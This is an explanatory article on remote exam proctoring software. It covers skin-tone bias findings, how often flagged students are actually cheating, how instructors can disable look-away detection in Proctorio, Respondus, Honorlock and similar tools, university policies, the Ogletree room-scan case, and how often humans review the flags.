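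To see whether the students' behaviour or surroundings could explain the gap, the team watched the 298 recordings still available. They found no significant differences by skin tone in possible cheating, noise or movement out of the picture. Students with darker and medium skin were somewhat more likely to be lit from behind or from the side, but the researchers doubted that this difference was large enough to explain the results.

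The researchers found signs of possible cheating in only 12 recordings, and the software had rated 8 of those as Low priority. An instructor who opened only the Medium and High sessions would have missed those 8. But this is an imperfect test of the software's accuracy, because the researchers counted repeatedly looking off camera as a possible sign of cheating. Some of the 12 recordings may show honest students who were thinking.

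The study also did not follow what happened to the students afterwards. According to a university report it cites, instructors never relied mainly on the software to identify the cheating they reported, but they used it as supporting evidence in three cases. Instructors told the researchers that informal use was more frequent, and such use may never appear in the university's records.

These results come from one version of one product in 2020. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, also found that exam software flagged students with certain skin tones more readily, so the problem was probably not limited to Louisville.

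Respondus has published a more favourable test. Klum and Smetters ran Respondus Monitor on 45,186 videos from a public collection made by Meta, in which 3,011 paid participants answered questions. Company staff found 92 false flags, a rate of about 0.2 per cent. In normal lighting, no skin tone had a higher rate than all the others, but in dark lighting the rate was significantly higher for the darkest skin tone. The company was testing new algorithms that reduced the 92 errors to 8.

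This test had many more videos than the Louisville study, and outsiders can inspect the material. But the participants were answering questions rather than taking exams, and the authors acknowledge that the videos lack some ordinary exam behaviour, such as students resting their heads on their hands. The rate per video also can't be used as the rate per exam, because a long exam gives the software far more time to make a mistake.

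Proctorio says in *Setting the Record Straight*, updated in October 2023, that outside auditors "found no measurable bias" in its face-detection models. It makes their reports available to current and prospective customers. The company rejects the test by Lucy Satheesan, the researcher whose finding about Black faces EFF cited, on the grounds that the image collection behind it includes children, cartoons and people hiding their faces, and that none of the pictures came from a webcam. This is a fair objection to using her figure as an error rate for real exams, but it does not explain the Louisville results, which came from real exams with a different company's software.

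*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (2025) studied the people who judge the recordings. It found that the nationality of the proctor and the test-taker may influence whether the proctor flags a rule violation, while gender and age do not. Neither this paper nor the audits of face detection show how often a look-away detector is wrong.

### How many flagged students are cheating?

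The chance that a flagged student cheated depends on both the detector's error rates and how common cheating is, so an instructor who knew only the error rates could not calculate it.

Suppose a university holds 1,000 exam sessions and students cheat in 20 of them. (All the numbers here are invented.) A look-away detector flags 12 of the 20 sessions with cheating (60 per cent) and 98 of the 980 honest ones (10 per cent).

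The instructor has 110 flagged sessions, of which 12, or about 11 per cent, involve cheating. The other 98 students are innocent, and 8 sessions with cheating have no flag. Honest sessions outnumber those with cheating by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among the honest sessions produces more flags than all the cheating does.

The flags would still be useful for choosing recordings to watch. If the instructor opened 110 sessions at random, about 2 would involve cheating, compared with 12 of the 110 flagged sessions. But an 11 per cent chance that a flagged session involved cheating is far below the "more likely than not" standard that Florida State applies.

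If cheating were more common, a flagged session would be more likely to involve it. With 200 cheating sessions out of 1,000 and the same error rates, the detector would flag 120 cheating sessions and 80 honest ones, so 60 per cent of the flagged sessions would involve cheating. Instructors rarely know how common cheating is in their classes.

A second piece of evidence can change the result considerably. In the example with 20 cheating sessions, the instructor might check the 110 flagged recordings for a voice that seems to be supplying answers. If such a voice occurs in half of all sessions with cheating and 5 per cent of honest ones, whether or not the student looks away, the instructor would hear it in 6 of the 12 flagged sessions with cheating and about 5 of the 98 honest ones. About 55 per cent of the sessions with both kinds of evidence would then involve cheating. If the second sign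 were a phone that appeared to be in use in half of the sessions with cheating but only 1 per cent of honest ones, the figure would rise to about 86 per cent.

This calculation works only if the second sign is independent of the first, meaning that honest students who look away are no more likely to show the second sign than honest students who don't. The extra data in Fair's case aren't independent, because hard questions can make an honest student look away, answer slowly and score badly. The slow answers and low scores therefore add little evidence of cheating. Repeated look-away flags aren't independent either. A student who habitually stares at the ceiling while thinking could get nine of them in one exam for the same innocent reason.

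## Can an instructor switch off eye tracking or another detector?

Instructors can often stop a look-away detector from affecting the suspicion score, but university guides to Proctorio, Respondus Monitor, Honorlock and Proctortrack list no separate switch for eye tracking. The closest controls are a slider in Proctorio, a sensitivity level in Respondus Monitor and a box in Honorlock that permits books, notes or scratch paper. None of these clearly stops the software from analysing the student's face.

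"Off" can mean four things:

- The software records nothing, so the detector has no picture or sound to work with.
- The software records the exam but does not analyse the recording for that event.
- The software detects the event but gives it no weight in the suspicion score.
- The software detects the event, and may count it, but the reviewer doesn't see the flag.

Setting a detector's weight to zero may satisfy a student who is worried about a false flag, provided the flag also disappears, but a student who objects to software measuring her face needs the analysis itself to stop. Usually the only certain way to stop the analysis is to leave the webcam off, which leaves the reviewer with no video to check for anything else, such as a second person in the room.

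### What locks when a Proctorio exam starts

Proctorio has two groups of controls. Exam Settings cover recording, restrictions such as blocking new browser tabs, identity and equipment checks, and tools such as a calculator. Behavior Settings control the flags and the suspicion score. According to Cal State Fullerton's *Proctorio Gradebook Overview*, instructors can turn off data collection only through the Exam Settings, not the Behavior Settings.

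Every exam setting is off until the instructor enables it, according to Ohio University's *Getting Started With Proctorio (Instructors)*, a guide to the service that the university made available in July 2026. The settings lock once any student begins the exam. A test account counts as a student, so it is safer for an instructor to try the settings on a separate quiz than on the real exam. Chico State's *Using Proctorio in Canvas* recommends giving students a short practice quiz with similar settings several days before the first proctored exam, and an instructor could also use that quiz to see what the software flags.

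An instructor who wants no look-away detection therefore has to decide before the first student opens the exam. If Record Video is left off, there is no video for the detector to analyze. Proctorio's 2021 settings guide listed no option to record video without automatically analyzing the student's movements.

The Proctorio settings page may not show everything that will happen in an exam. On the exam platform YouTestMe, the platform's configuration overrides Proctorio's. YouTestMe also tells customers to enable some recording options together with the checks they depend on, such as Record Audio with Verify Audio.

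Ohio University's guide contradicts itself about whether the Behavior Settings lock too. One passage lists "behavior/flagging considerations" among the locked settings, while another says instructors can change the Behavior Settings at any time. The University of Pittsburgh warns that settings lock if an instructor has not set up the exam profile before the first attempt, but it does not distinguish the Behavior Settings from the others. Cal State Fullerton and Oregon State Ecampus tell instructors that they can change the Behavior Settings later, so these settings probably do not lock.

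### Setting a Proctorio weight to zero

Proctorio calls its weight sliders Frame Metrics. The behaviour settings named in Texas State University's *Proctorio Quick Reference Guide* include head movement and multiple faces, but not eye movement. Proctorio's *Frequently Asked Questions* now says the software does not track eye movements, though the company may use face detection to check that test-takers are not looking away for an extended period. An instructor who wants to "turn off eye tracking" should therefore set Head Movement to zero.

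A weight of zero can remove the flag as well as its effect on the score. University of Michigan's *Proctorio Flag New Windows or Tabs* tells instructors to use a zero weight to disable the flag for leaving the exam page. Cal State Fullerton says instructors must give the same event a weight of at least one to ensure that it appears in the incident log, the list of events beside the recording. Both universities describe only this event. YouTestMe says that a Head Movement weight of zero disables detection of looking away, but its instructions for disabling AI completely also require the customer to turn off Verify Video and Verify Audio.

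Those extra steps can matter because a live proctor may react to something that doesn't affect the score. If an instructor sets the Speaking weight to zero and leaves Verify Audio on, speech no longer raises the score, but the proctor still receives a "Detected Speaking" alert. Proctorio also alerts live proctors when a mobile phone appears in the picture, although that alert never affects the suspicion level.

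A reviewer can also hide flags without changing any weights. Cal State Fullerton describes a filter for the incident log that shows Proctorio's incidents, the instructor's own annotations, or both. Choosing annotations only hides the software's flags from the log. The university describes the filter as changing only the view, so the student's score could still appear as a red percentage beside her name.

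Proctorio's suspicion level depends on both sliders and separate switches for "abnormalities", which compare each student with the rest of the class. The software needs more than three attempts to calculate these comparisons. If an instructor sets Head Movement to zero, it's worth checking the switches too, in case a related comparison is still on. Oregon State Ecampus warns that comparisons of students' surroundings may not help in small classes.

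Weights have also affected students during the exam. Taft College's *Proctorio Guide to Settings* (2020) describes Intelligent Scan, which made students scan their surroundings during the exam as their suspicion level rose. Oregon State University warned in its 2021 recommendations, *Proctorio Automated Proctoring*, that the exam clock kept running during room scans. A student who often looked up to think could therefore have lost time, and lowering the weight afterwards would not have restored that time. Proctorio now says that periodic desk scans happen at random intervals, so the suspicion level may no longer trigger them.

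### Does Proctorio still analyse a face when the weight is zero?

Temple University's *Best Practices*, a 2021 Proctorio guide for instructors, says that the software measures each characteristic in every image, even when the corresponding setting is off. If that is still true, setting the Head Movement weight to zero removes head movement from the score, but the software still measures it.

The evidence that Temple's description is still true is mixed. *How to understand the proctoring report*, which the test-preparation company MeasureUp had online in December 2025, contains nearly the same sentence. Both organisations may have copied an older explanation from Proctorio, so the match is weak evidence about the current software. Proctorio now says that it uses algorithms for face and gaze detection only "if certain settings are enabled", but does not name the settings. Temple's description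 could still be correct if Proctorio means Record Video, but it is out of date if Proctorio means the Head Movement weight.

Ohio University and MeasureUp both allow changes to the weights at any time and mention no exception for a slider that was at zero. An instructor could presumably give an exam with Head Movement at zero and raise the weight a week later. To include looking away in the recalculated score, the software must either have measured it during the exam or analyse the recording afterwards. Temple's description is therefore plausible, but the software might instead analyse the recording only when an instructor asks for it.

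A university that wants to promise its students "no eye tracking" should ask Proctorio whether the software still calculates head position when the weight is zero, and whether it stores the result. Until Proctorio answers, the university can safely promise only that looking away will not count towards the score.

### Does Proctorio's suspicion level start at zero?

Some university guides seem to contradict Proctorio's claim that the suspicion level stays at zero until an administrator changes the settings. The University of Michigan says most preset behaviour settings assign a weight above zero to leaving the exam page. Taft College told instructors to choose "Moderate", and the software then filled in the Frame Metrics for them.

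Both accounts can be right if a new exam starts with every weight at zero and a preset then raises several at once. This fits Ohio University's current instructions, which are to select a profile or use the sliders. An instructor who picks a preset has technically changed the settings, as Proctorio says, but may never have looked at the Head Movement slider.

Universities have encouraged instructors to use presets. In 2021, Oregon State University recommended a preset called "Recommended" for closed-book exams and "Open Note" for exams that allowed any extra materials, including a calculator. Temple called the "Recommended" settings "more than acceptable" and advised against "Custom" until instructors understood the settings. An instructor who followed this advice probably had at least one weight above zero. For the calculus exam with scratch paper, Oregon State would recommend "Open Note",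 but its guide doesn't give the weight for looking away under either preset, so the instructor would have to check the slider.

MeasureUp says that the "technical abnormalities" are selected by default. Temple's guide describes one of these, Exam Collusion, which highlights students who take the exam at the same time on the same network. If Exam Collusion is on by default, two flatmates who take the exam at the same time on a shared internet connection could have a suspicion level above zero before anyone changes a setting. But MeasureUp may have chosen this default for its own customers.

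### Respondus Monitor's sensitivity levels

Respondus Monitor has only its three sensitivity levels, none of which is "off", and no slider for an individual detector. An instructor can change the level even after the exam.

The Strict level checks whether the student's eyes are in the picture, which is different from working out where they are looking. It is the level most likely to sound like eye tracking because, according to Respondus, its flag for a partly hidden face also appears when both eyes aren't visible.

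The Relaxed setting would probably help the calculus student as she bends over her paper, because the software can detect her. According to Grand Valley State University, the software still adds a flag when it cannot detect a person, so a student who leans out of the picture to pick up a pencil would be flagged.

To avoid face analysis entirely, an instructor has to turn off webcam recording. UNC Charlotte's *How to Disable Webcam Recording in Respondus Monitor for Select Students* explains how to do this for particular students while keeping it on for the rest of the class. The instructor has to make this change before the exam but can choose the sensitivity level later.

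### Honorlock's permissions

Honorlock uses on/off options. Ohio State University's *Honorlock Proctoring Settings* describes one group that controls what the software records or blocks and another, called Student Guidelines, that controls what students may do. Honorlock forbids each behaviour in the guidelines unless the instructor allows it, and allowing it can also switch off or weaken a detector. The University of Minnesota's instructor guide, *Honorlock*, is the source for the effect on looking down listed in the table's last row.

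| What the instructor allows | Effect on flags |
|---|---|
| Background noise | No flags for talking |
| Taking the exam in a public area | No flags for several faces |
| Headphones | No flag, and no request to remove them |
| Open book, notes or scratch paper | Face sensor less sensitive, to prevent flags for looking down |

None of these options, and none of the settings listed in the University of Arizona's *Honorlock*, deals with looking away in general. Honorlock's *Test Taker & Exam Administrator FAQ* describes face detection that flags a missing face or several faces. The calculus student's instructor should therefore tick "Scratch Paper Allowed", so that the student knows she may use paper and is less likely to be falsely flagged. The University of Minnesota doesn't say how much less sensitive the sensor becomes, or whether the change helps a student who puts her paper beside the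 keyboard and looks sideways.

The permissions set both what students may do and what the software flags, so an instructor may have to give up more monitoring than intended. For example, an instructor whose students live in noisy flats may want fewer flags for other people's conversations. Allowing background noise stops those flags, but it also stops flags for a friend reading out answers. Students see the permissions before they start, so they know the rule has changed. In Proctorio, the instructor could lower the audio weight without changing what students may do.

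If an instructor changes Honorlock's settings while an exam is open, the change affects only attempts that start later, so students who started at different times may have different rules. Ohio State advises instructors not to make changes once students have begun. An instructor who forgot to allow scratch paper can still disregard the resulting flags, but Honorlock has no documented way to recalculate finished sessions, unlike Proctorio and Respondus Monitor.

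Honorlock also has two ways to turn off everything at once. With the "Simulated" setting, students take the exam as if the software were proctoring them, but it records and flags nothing. A bypass PIN lets an individual student take the exam without proctoring. The University of Minnesota tells staff to enter the PIN themselves and never give it to the student. Results for an exam taken with the PIN show a grey "Proctoring Bypassed" flag.

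### Proctortrack and other services

Illinois State University's *Configuring the Settings of a Proctortrack Exam*, updated in April 2026, lists controls for identity scans, permitted resources, individual students, and allowed websites and applications. It doesn't mention a setting that turns off flags for looking away or changes how much they count. Instructors can allow notes, but the university doesn't say whether this makes the software less likely to flag a student who looks down at them. Proctortrack may not work like Honorlock in this respect.

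Drouin explains in *Exam Settings* that instructors using SmarterProctoring can turn off the webcam and microphone, for example when a proctor is in the room, but can't turn off screen recording in an exam taken on a computer.

"Sensitivity" can also mean different things in different products. ProctorU Record+ has sensitivity settings, as Respondus Monitor does, but those in Record+ include rules about what students may use. Pearson's *Use ProctorU Record+* tells instructors to choose High to restrict all resources, and says they can edit the restrictions under Low, Medium or Custom. An instructor who chose Low just to get fewer flags for head movement might also allow students to open new browser tabs.

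YouTestMe also has its own scoring system, which gives each metric a weight of 1 by default. A metric therefore counts unless someone lowers its weight or leaves it out of the exam's template.

### How a weight can reverse a ranking

Suppose a product calculates a suspicion score as the weighted average of three event rates, each of which is the percentage of the exam during which a detector registers its event. The weights are 3 for looking away (labelled "gaze"), 1 for audio, and 2 for leaving the exam page.

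Student A looks away for 20 per cent of the exam, has audio events for 5 per cent and never leaves the page. To calculate her score, the software multiplies each rate by its weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight of 6:

(3 × 20 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 6 = 10.8 per cent

Student B rarely looks away but spends 10 per cent of the exam on another page. The table compares their scores before and after the instructor sets the gaze weight to zero.

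| Student | Gaze rate | Audio rate | Leaving-page rate | Score, gaze weight 3 | Score, gaze weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 0% | 10.8% | 1.7% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The order reverses. Student B's score also goes up, although B's exam has not changed. The total weight has fallen from 6 to 3, so the time B spent on another page now makes up more of the average. An instructor who compared only B's two scores might think the software had found new evidence.

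The instructor can get this result without setting the gaze weight to zero. With the other weights unchanged, the two students have equal scores when the gaze weight is about 1.1, and B ranks higher at any lower weight.

The more useful ranking depends on the exam rules. If students could write on paper but not visit other websites, looking at B first makes sense. If they could use an online textbook but no written notes, B's time on another page may be innocent and A's glances may deserve more attention.

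A vendor's real formula may work differently. Cal State Fullerton says Proctorio calculates a suspicion level from suspicious frames and abnormal behaviour, which the software measures against the rest of the class. A student's score could therefore change as classmates finish the exam, even if the weights stay the same. The university advises instructors to use the class comparisons only after everyone has finished.

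### Changing the weights after seeing the results

Changing weights after an exam can reduce the effect of uninformative flags. Oregon State Ecampus suggests lowering the Audio Levels weight if the software flags background noise in almost every student's home. This is justified because the instructor has learned that the detector is picking up ordinary household noise, and the change applies to every student. Lowering the Head Movement weight would be justified for the same reason after a calculus exam in which the whole class wrote on paper.

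But Oregon State Ecampus also tells instructors that the right settings should flag some students, though not all, and that ideally only a few scores will warrant review. This is a poor way to choose weights, because an instructor who adjusts the sliders until a few students stand out will flag a few even if nobody cheated. If half the class shared answers, a short list would miss most of them.

An instructor can also adjust the weights to match a suspicion. Suppose the instructor in the example already suspects student B, but A ranks higher under the original weights. The instructor decides that looking away is unreliable and sets its weight to zero, which moves B to the top. The decision might be reasonable, since look-away flags are weak evidence. But if the instructor made the change because it moved B up the list, B's new rank is not further evidence against B. The time B spent on another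 page is still worth checking, as it was before the change.

An instructor is less likely to do this by accident if they choose the weights before seeing any results and make later changes only for reasons that apply to the whole class. Proctorio also has a display option that hides students' identities. Cal State Fullerton describes it as a way to prepare results for sharing, but an instructor could also turn it on before adjusting the weights. None of the Proctorio guides cited here mentions a history of earlier weights, so an instructor who might later have to explain a score should save the original results and note what changed.

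Respondus Monitor has only three levels, which gives an instructor less room to adjust the ranking to fit a suspicion. For Proctorio, Chico State advises instructors to use what they learn from one exam to adjust, for future exams, any settings that caused unnecessary flags. An instructor who changes the settings only for future exams is left with a noisy ranking for the current one, but can't choose the new weights by watching which student moves to the top.

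## Who limits the instructor's choice of detectors?

An instructor can choose only among the settings the software offers, and other people have usually narrowed these first. The vendor decides which controls exist, and the university's administrators decide which ones instructors can see or change. A department or an outside exam body may also choose and configure the product before the instructor has any say.

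According to La Salle University's Honorlock guide for faculty (2025), an administrator chooses which proctoring settings instructors can see and which they can change. A lock icon marks the settings they can't change. If an administrator locked webcam recording on, an instructor could no longer stop face analysis by leaving the webcam off.

### Defaults and campus rules

Instructors can change a default setting, unlike a locked one, but the default applies to every exam whose instructor never checks the settings. CapRadio, a public radio station in California, reported in 2023 that, according to a Cal State San Marcos spokesperson, the default settings in Respondus included webcam monitoring and room scanning. Instructors who didn't want these functions had to turn them off, whereas Proctorio's exam settings start switched off.

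The Cal State system held a Respondus Monitor licence for all its campuses until July 2021, when it let the licence expire. By the time of the report, the campuses had very different rules.

| Campus | Rule on proctoring software |
|---|---|
| Cal Poly Pomona | Strict policy against its use |
| San Diego State | Respondus Monitor only at an instructor's request, with approval from the dean's office |
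| Chico State | Discouraged; students must be able to opt out and take an alternative assessment |
| Cal State San Marcos | Respondus available, with room scans and webcam monitoring on by default |

The same calculus instructor could therefore use Respondus Monitor in San Marcos, need a dean's approval in San Diego and have no access to it in Pomona. Since January 2023, California law has also barred proctoring companies from collecting or using personal information that they don't need to provide the service.

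### Features that universities have switched off

In March 2021, the University of Wisconsin–Madison had Honorlock turn off a feature for the whole campus after three students with darker skin said the software had failed to recognise their faces and paused their exams. Government Technology's *Anti-Cheating Software Drawing Criticism at Universities* reports that the university disabled Honorlock's facial-recognition features, but the spokesperson it quotes said the university had asked Honorlock to disable "the exam pause feature", a narrower change.

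Honorlock's chief executive said that this feature sometimes paused an exam when a student looked away from the camera or sat in low light. If Honorlock disabled only the pause, its face detection may have kept running and adding flags, but detection errors could no longer pause an exam. Honorlock told the university it had no data showing a problem with particular skin colours, but the university still asked for the change as a precaution. Because the university had to ask Honorlock, an instructor who noticed the problem probably couldn't have fixed it alone.

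Lamar University in Texas removed Honorlock's Side Camera, which adds a second view of the student, in February 2026 for practical reasons. According to the university's *Honorlock Update*, support staff had received multiple requests for help with the feature, and differences in students' equipment caused problems that were hard to solve during a high-stakes exam. Lamar will reconsider the feature after testing a dedicated app that Honorlock is developing.

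Removing a camera can also remove evidence that would help an innocent student. A side view of the desk might let a reviewer see that the calculus student was writing on permitted paper.

Purdue University lets instructors change the settings but tells them which to choose. Its *Environment Check and Second Camera Guidance*, updated on 27 March 2026, applies to the West Lafayette campus. Under this guidance, instructors who use Respondus Monitor should turn off the room scan, labelled "Environmental Check" in the settings, and leave the second-camera requirement off. Those who use Honorlock or any other tool should not ask for a room scan.

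A Purdue instructor could still ignore this, so the university tells students who are uncomfortable with a required scan to ask the instructor for an alternative, and to contact its Office of Student Rights and Responsibilities if they need more help. Lamar students don't need such a procedure for the side camera because instructors can't turn it on.

### The Ohio room-scan ruling

Purdue bases its guidance on a 2022 court decision in Ohio. Aaron Ogletree was studying chemistry at Cleveland State, a public university, in spring 2021. In January, he objected to a line in a course syllabus that allowed the professor and proctors to ask students to show their surroundings. The professor removed the line three days later.

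On 17 February, about two hours before a remote test, the university's testing service emailed Ogletree that a proctor would check his surroundings. He replied that he had confidential tax documents lying around and no time to secure them. When the proctor asked for a scan, he showed his bedroom for less than a minute. Other students taking the test could see such scans.

The professor's change to the syllabus did not prevent the room scan in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found that the university had no written policy requiring or recommending room scans and left the choice of proctoring tools to faculty. But the testing service's coordinator had told the proctor to do the scan, and the proctor presumed one was required unless the professor said otherwise. Respondus and Honorlock, which the university used for other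 exams, both included a room scan in their prerecorded instructions.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, including public universities. Cleveland State argued that a room scan was not a search. It relied on *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a caseworker's visit to a welfare recipient's home was not a search, partly because a recipient who refused would lose only the benefit. The university said a room scan was even less intrusive because no official entered the home and the student chose where to point the camera.

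The district court disagreed. It read *Wyman* and similar cases as covering narrow circumstances where every recipient of a benefit had to accept a limited inspection to get it. Cleveland State's proctors and professors enforced their policy unevenly, and students could not be sure what would happen if they refused.

The court then assessed whether the search was reasonable by weighing the privacy interest, the character of the intrusion, the university's reason for the scan and how well the scan served that reason. The scan was brief, but it took place in Ogletree's home, at short notice, when the pandemic had left him few alternatives. The court accepted that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim. But Cleveland State offered little evidence that scans prevented it, and the court would not find them effective given a record of "sporadic and discretionary use".

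This reasoning doesn't imply that look-away detectors are unconstitutional. Ogletree himself named AI that detects suspicious movement as one alternative to a scan. Cleveland State replied that the proctoring programs he suggested were not effective substitutes and were sometimes inappropriate for students with disabilities.

In December 2022, the court ordered Cleveland State not to scan Ogletree's room unless it had his express consent or offered a reasonable alternative (Cassulo, *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ*, 2023). The judge declined to extend the order to other students, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cleveland State Student Wins Court Ban on Dorm Room Exam Scans* (2022).

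The university appealed this limited ruling, and PacerMonitor, a website that tracks federal cases, lists the appeal as terminated on 4 December 2023. Benne writes in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that the decision was later vacated, or set aside, for procedural reasons. It therefore no longer binds anyone, but a procedural outcome doesn't establish that room scans are lawful.

Benne also points out that the district court never analysed whether Ogletree had consented by performing the scan. Benne thinks a future court addressing this question should consider the unequal power of teachers and students and require that the student knew about the right to refuse.

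Purdue's guidance cites the 2022 ruling but not its later history. The university can reasonably stay cautious while the constitutional question is open, but the ruling doesn't oblige it to. Lawyers for the University of Nebraska were less restrictive even when the ruling was new. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Online exam proctoring guidance for faculty*, from autumn 2022, told instructors they could keep using Respondus Monitor and needed no consent form for a scan. It discouraged scans of private homes and advised instructors to have a valid reason for any they required. An instructor's choice can depend on how cautiously the university's lawyers treat the same ruling.

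### When the department or exam body chooses

Balash, Korkes and colleagues (2023), in *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring*, asked instructors at George Washington University about their choices in the 2020–21 academic year. They emailed 3,460 instructors in December 2021. Of these, 152 (4.4 per cent) responded and 125 completed the survey, 26 of whom had used proctoring tools.

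Six of the 26 said their department required online proctoring, and two mentioned standardised tests. One medical instructor wrote that the department's product was "already set up in my courses for me". A nursing instructor said that students also took standardised exams from the testing company ATI, which used Proctorio for online exams. The instructors were answering an open question, so others may have had the same requirements without mentioning them.

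Eight of the 26 users surveyed said they had enabled eye-movement tracking, but the researchers could not check anyone's settings. Fifteen of the 26 had most recently used Respondus, which has no documented eye-tracking switch, so some of the eight may have misunderstood what their software did. The survey covered few users, all from one university during the pandemic, so it can't show how common eye tracking is in 2026.

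In other answers, instructors described making their own choices. One kept the Respondus warnings that tell students their face is out of view turned off, but still watched the recordings for serious violations. Another stopped using the camera halfway through, partly because students had become so anxious that they emailed to explain every movement.

Of the 99 instructors who did not use proctoring, 34 said they replaced exams with other work, such as projects and papers, and 14 said they made exams open-book. Instructors whose departments don't mandate the software can make either change instead of choosing detectors.

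### Disability accommodations

An accommodation can require different settings for one student even if the instructor prefers the same settings for everyone. For example, a student whose eye condition causes involuntary movements might need to take the exam without look-away detection.

Proctorio advises exam administrators that institutions should offer adjusted settings or other ways to take the assessment to students with varying levels of ability. Its accommodation settings can apply to an individual, a group or a whole exam. On some exam platforms, an instructor can also disable Proctorio for one student, who then takes the exam at a testing centre or with a human proctor approved by the institution.

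Honorlock has a field where the instructor enters a student's name and accommodation details. According to La Salle's guide, only Honorlock's proctors can see this field. The guide doesn't say that an entry changes what the software flags. A student who is allowed to look away could therefore still be flagged. A university reviewer might not know about her accommodation, so the instructor should tell the reviewer separately.

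Individual accommodations also don't help students who have no diagnosis or don't want to disclose one. If an instructor lowers the look-away weight for the whole class, these students benefit without having to ask.

### Who can switch off a detector of AI-written text?

Turnitin's software checks students' writing for copied text and can estimate how much of the writing is AI-generated. Instructors have less control over this AI detector than Proctorio users have over look-away flags. Turnitin's settings guide for administrators says that AI detection is on by default and that administrators control whether it stays on. An older Turnitin FAQ, *AI Writing Detection Capabilities*, says yes to the question of whether "I or my admin" can suppress the AI indicator, but it describes only a setting for administrators.

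A university can have one main Turnitin account with smaller accounts under it. If the main administrator turns AI detection off, the administrators of the smaller accounts can't turn it on without permission. They can turn it off in their own accounts even if it is on in the main one. The main administrator can therefore forbid the detector throughout the university, but the guide describes no way to force every part of the university to use it.

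An instructor can avoid the AI score by not using Turnitin, but would also lose its plagiarism check. Instructors at the University at Buffalo enable Turnitin separately for each assignment, according to the university's *Turnitin in UB Learns*.

Copyleaks, another tool, gives instructors a separate switch for AI detection. Utah Valley University's *Disabling AI Content Detection Option* explains that instructors can turn detection off for an assignment at any time. It is also on by default there, so it runs unless the instructor turns it off.

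Some universities have made the decision for all their instructors. According to Drexel University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, the university turned the detector off from 22 September 2023, less than six months after Turnitin launched it, so Drexel's instructors can't use it. That early decision doesn't show how many universities have turned the detector off by 2026.

### Instructor discretion or central control?

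Instructors know things about an exam that a central office may not, such as whether students will be writing on paper. They may also know about students' lives at home. One participant in the survey by Balash and colleagues asked how it could be right to penalise a student for looking away while caring for a child or an elderly person.

But this discretion can lead to unequal treatment. Suppose two instructors teach sections of the same calculus course and give the same exam. The first sets the look-away weight to zero and the second sets it high. A student in the second section is then more likely to face a review than a student in the first who glances at their paper just as often. According to Balash and colleagues, departments required proctoring to try to make assessment more uniform. That is a good reason to use common settings for a shared exam, provided someone who knows the exam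 chooses them.

Central staff may also understand the software better. In the survey, 32 of the 125 instructors said they did not know how proctoring tools worked. Some users assumed that the university had already checked the software's safety. If instructors rely on the university to check it, the university needs to have done so. A central office can also notice patterns, because complaints that look like isolated glitches to individual instructors may all reach the same support desk.

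The university also has legal reasons to take control. Ogletree sued Cleveland State, not his professor, and the court counted the inconsistent use of room scans against the university. A consistent policy would have removed one of the court's objections, though it would not by itself have made the scans lawful.

Central decisions can also spread a mistake. A poor default affects every instructor who doesn't change it, and a locked setting affects even those who know it is wrong for their exam. The case for central control is therefore much stronger for removing a feature than for imposing one. Lamar could remove an unreliable camera without knowing anything about a particular exam. A university that required look-away detection in every exam would have to assume that looking away means much the same thing in all of them, but students who are allowed scratch paper look away to use it.

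## Does human review correct the software's mistakes?

The software will flag some honest students whoever chooses the detectors, and vendors and universities rely on people to correct those mistakes. A reviewer has to look at a false flag before clearing it, so the chance that review clears a false flag is the review rate multiplied by the chance that a reviewer who looks at the flag clears it. If instructors open half of the flagged sessions and clear 90 per cent of the false flags they find, review clears 45 per cent of all false flags. Even reviewers who made no mistakes would clear only 50 per cent, because nobody opens the other half of the sessions.

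### How often does anyone look?

Until May 2021, ProctorU sold a service in which software alone monitored the exam and the customer was left to review the flags. ProctorU (2021) said it withdrew the service partly because schools and testing authorities had reviewed only about 11 per cent of the sessions that its AI tagged as suspicious. The company also acknowledged that such software could flag meaningless events, such as a student repeatedly rubbing their eyes or a dog barking, and that review took instructors too long. It estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam with 150 students would take up to nine hours, or 3.6 minutes per student, which assumes that the instructor skips most of each recording.

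The announcement quotes guidance from two testing-industry associations, which accept that recording an exam can be better than leaving it unproctored, "provided the videos are all actually reviewed". A review rate of 11 per cent falls far short of that.

According to eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring*, ProctorU employees would now be the first to review every session that the software flagged, unless the university chose a live proctor instead. Higher Ed Dive adds that a trained proctor and one other person would have to verify suspicious behaviour before the instructor received a report. ProctorU had a commercial reason to publicise a low review rate, since it was moving customers to the human proctoring that it also sells. ProctorU didn't say in its announcement how many sessions it analysed, over what period, or what it counted as a review. But the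 low rate also reflected badly on its product, and the company could point to an outside audit with a similar result.

That audit came from the University of Iowa. *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020), the official summary by the Board of Regents, State of Iowa, recommends procedures "to consistently review Proctorio alerts" but gives no percentages. Miller (2020) reported the percentages in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, an article for the Gazette, a local newspaper. The auditors examined online courses from autumn 2019, before the pandemic. The university's Distance and Online Education department had offered to review alerts for instructors, but 73 per cent had declined. In their courses, only 14 per cent of alerts were reviewed, compared with more than 90 per cent where the department did the reviewing.

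The well-known 14 per cent therefore covers only the courses whose instructors turned down help, and the rate for the whole university was probably higher. If instructors in both groups had the same number of alerts on average, the overall rate would have been at least 34 or 35 per cent (0.73 × 14 + 0.27 × 90). Miller doesn't give the number of alerts in each group, so this is only a rough estimate.

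Instructors chose whether to accept the department's help, so the two groups of courses may have differed in other ways. Still, a gap between 14 and 90 per cent is hard to explain unless it mattered who handled the alerts. The department's staff had taken on the job of reviewing them, while instructors had to fit it in around their other work. Iowa's managers responded by making departmental review the default.

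Later accounts disagree about what the percentages count.

| Account | ProctorU's figure | Iowa's figure |
|---|---|---|
| ProctorU | About 11% of flagged sessions | 14% of flagged sessions |
| EFF | About 10% of faculty members | 14% of faculty members |
| Miller | Not mentioned | 14% of alerts, in courses whose instructors declined help |

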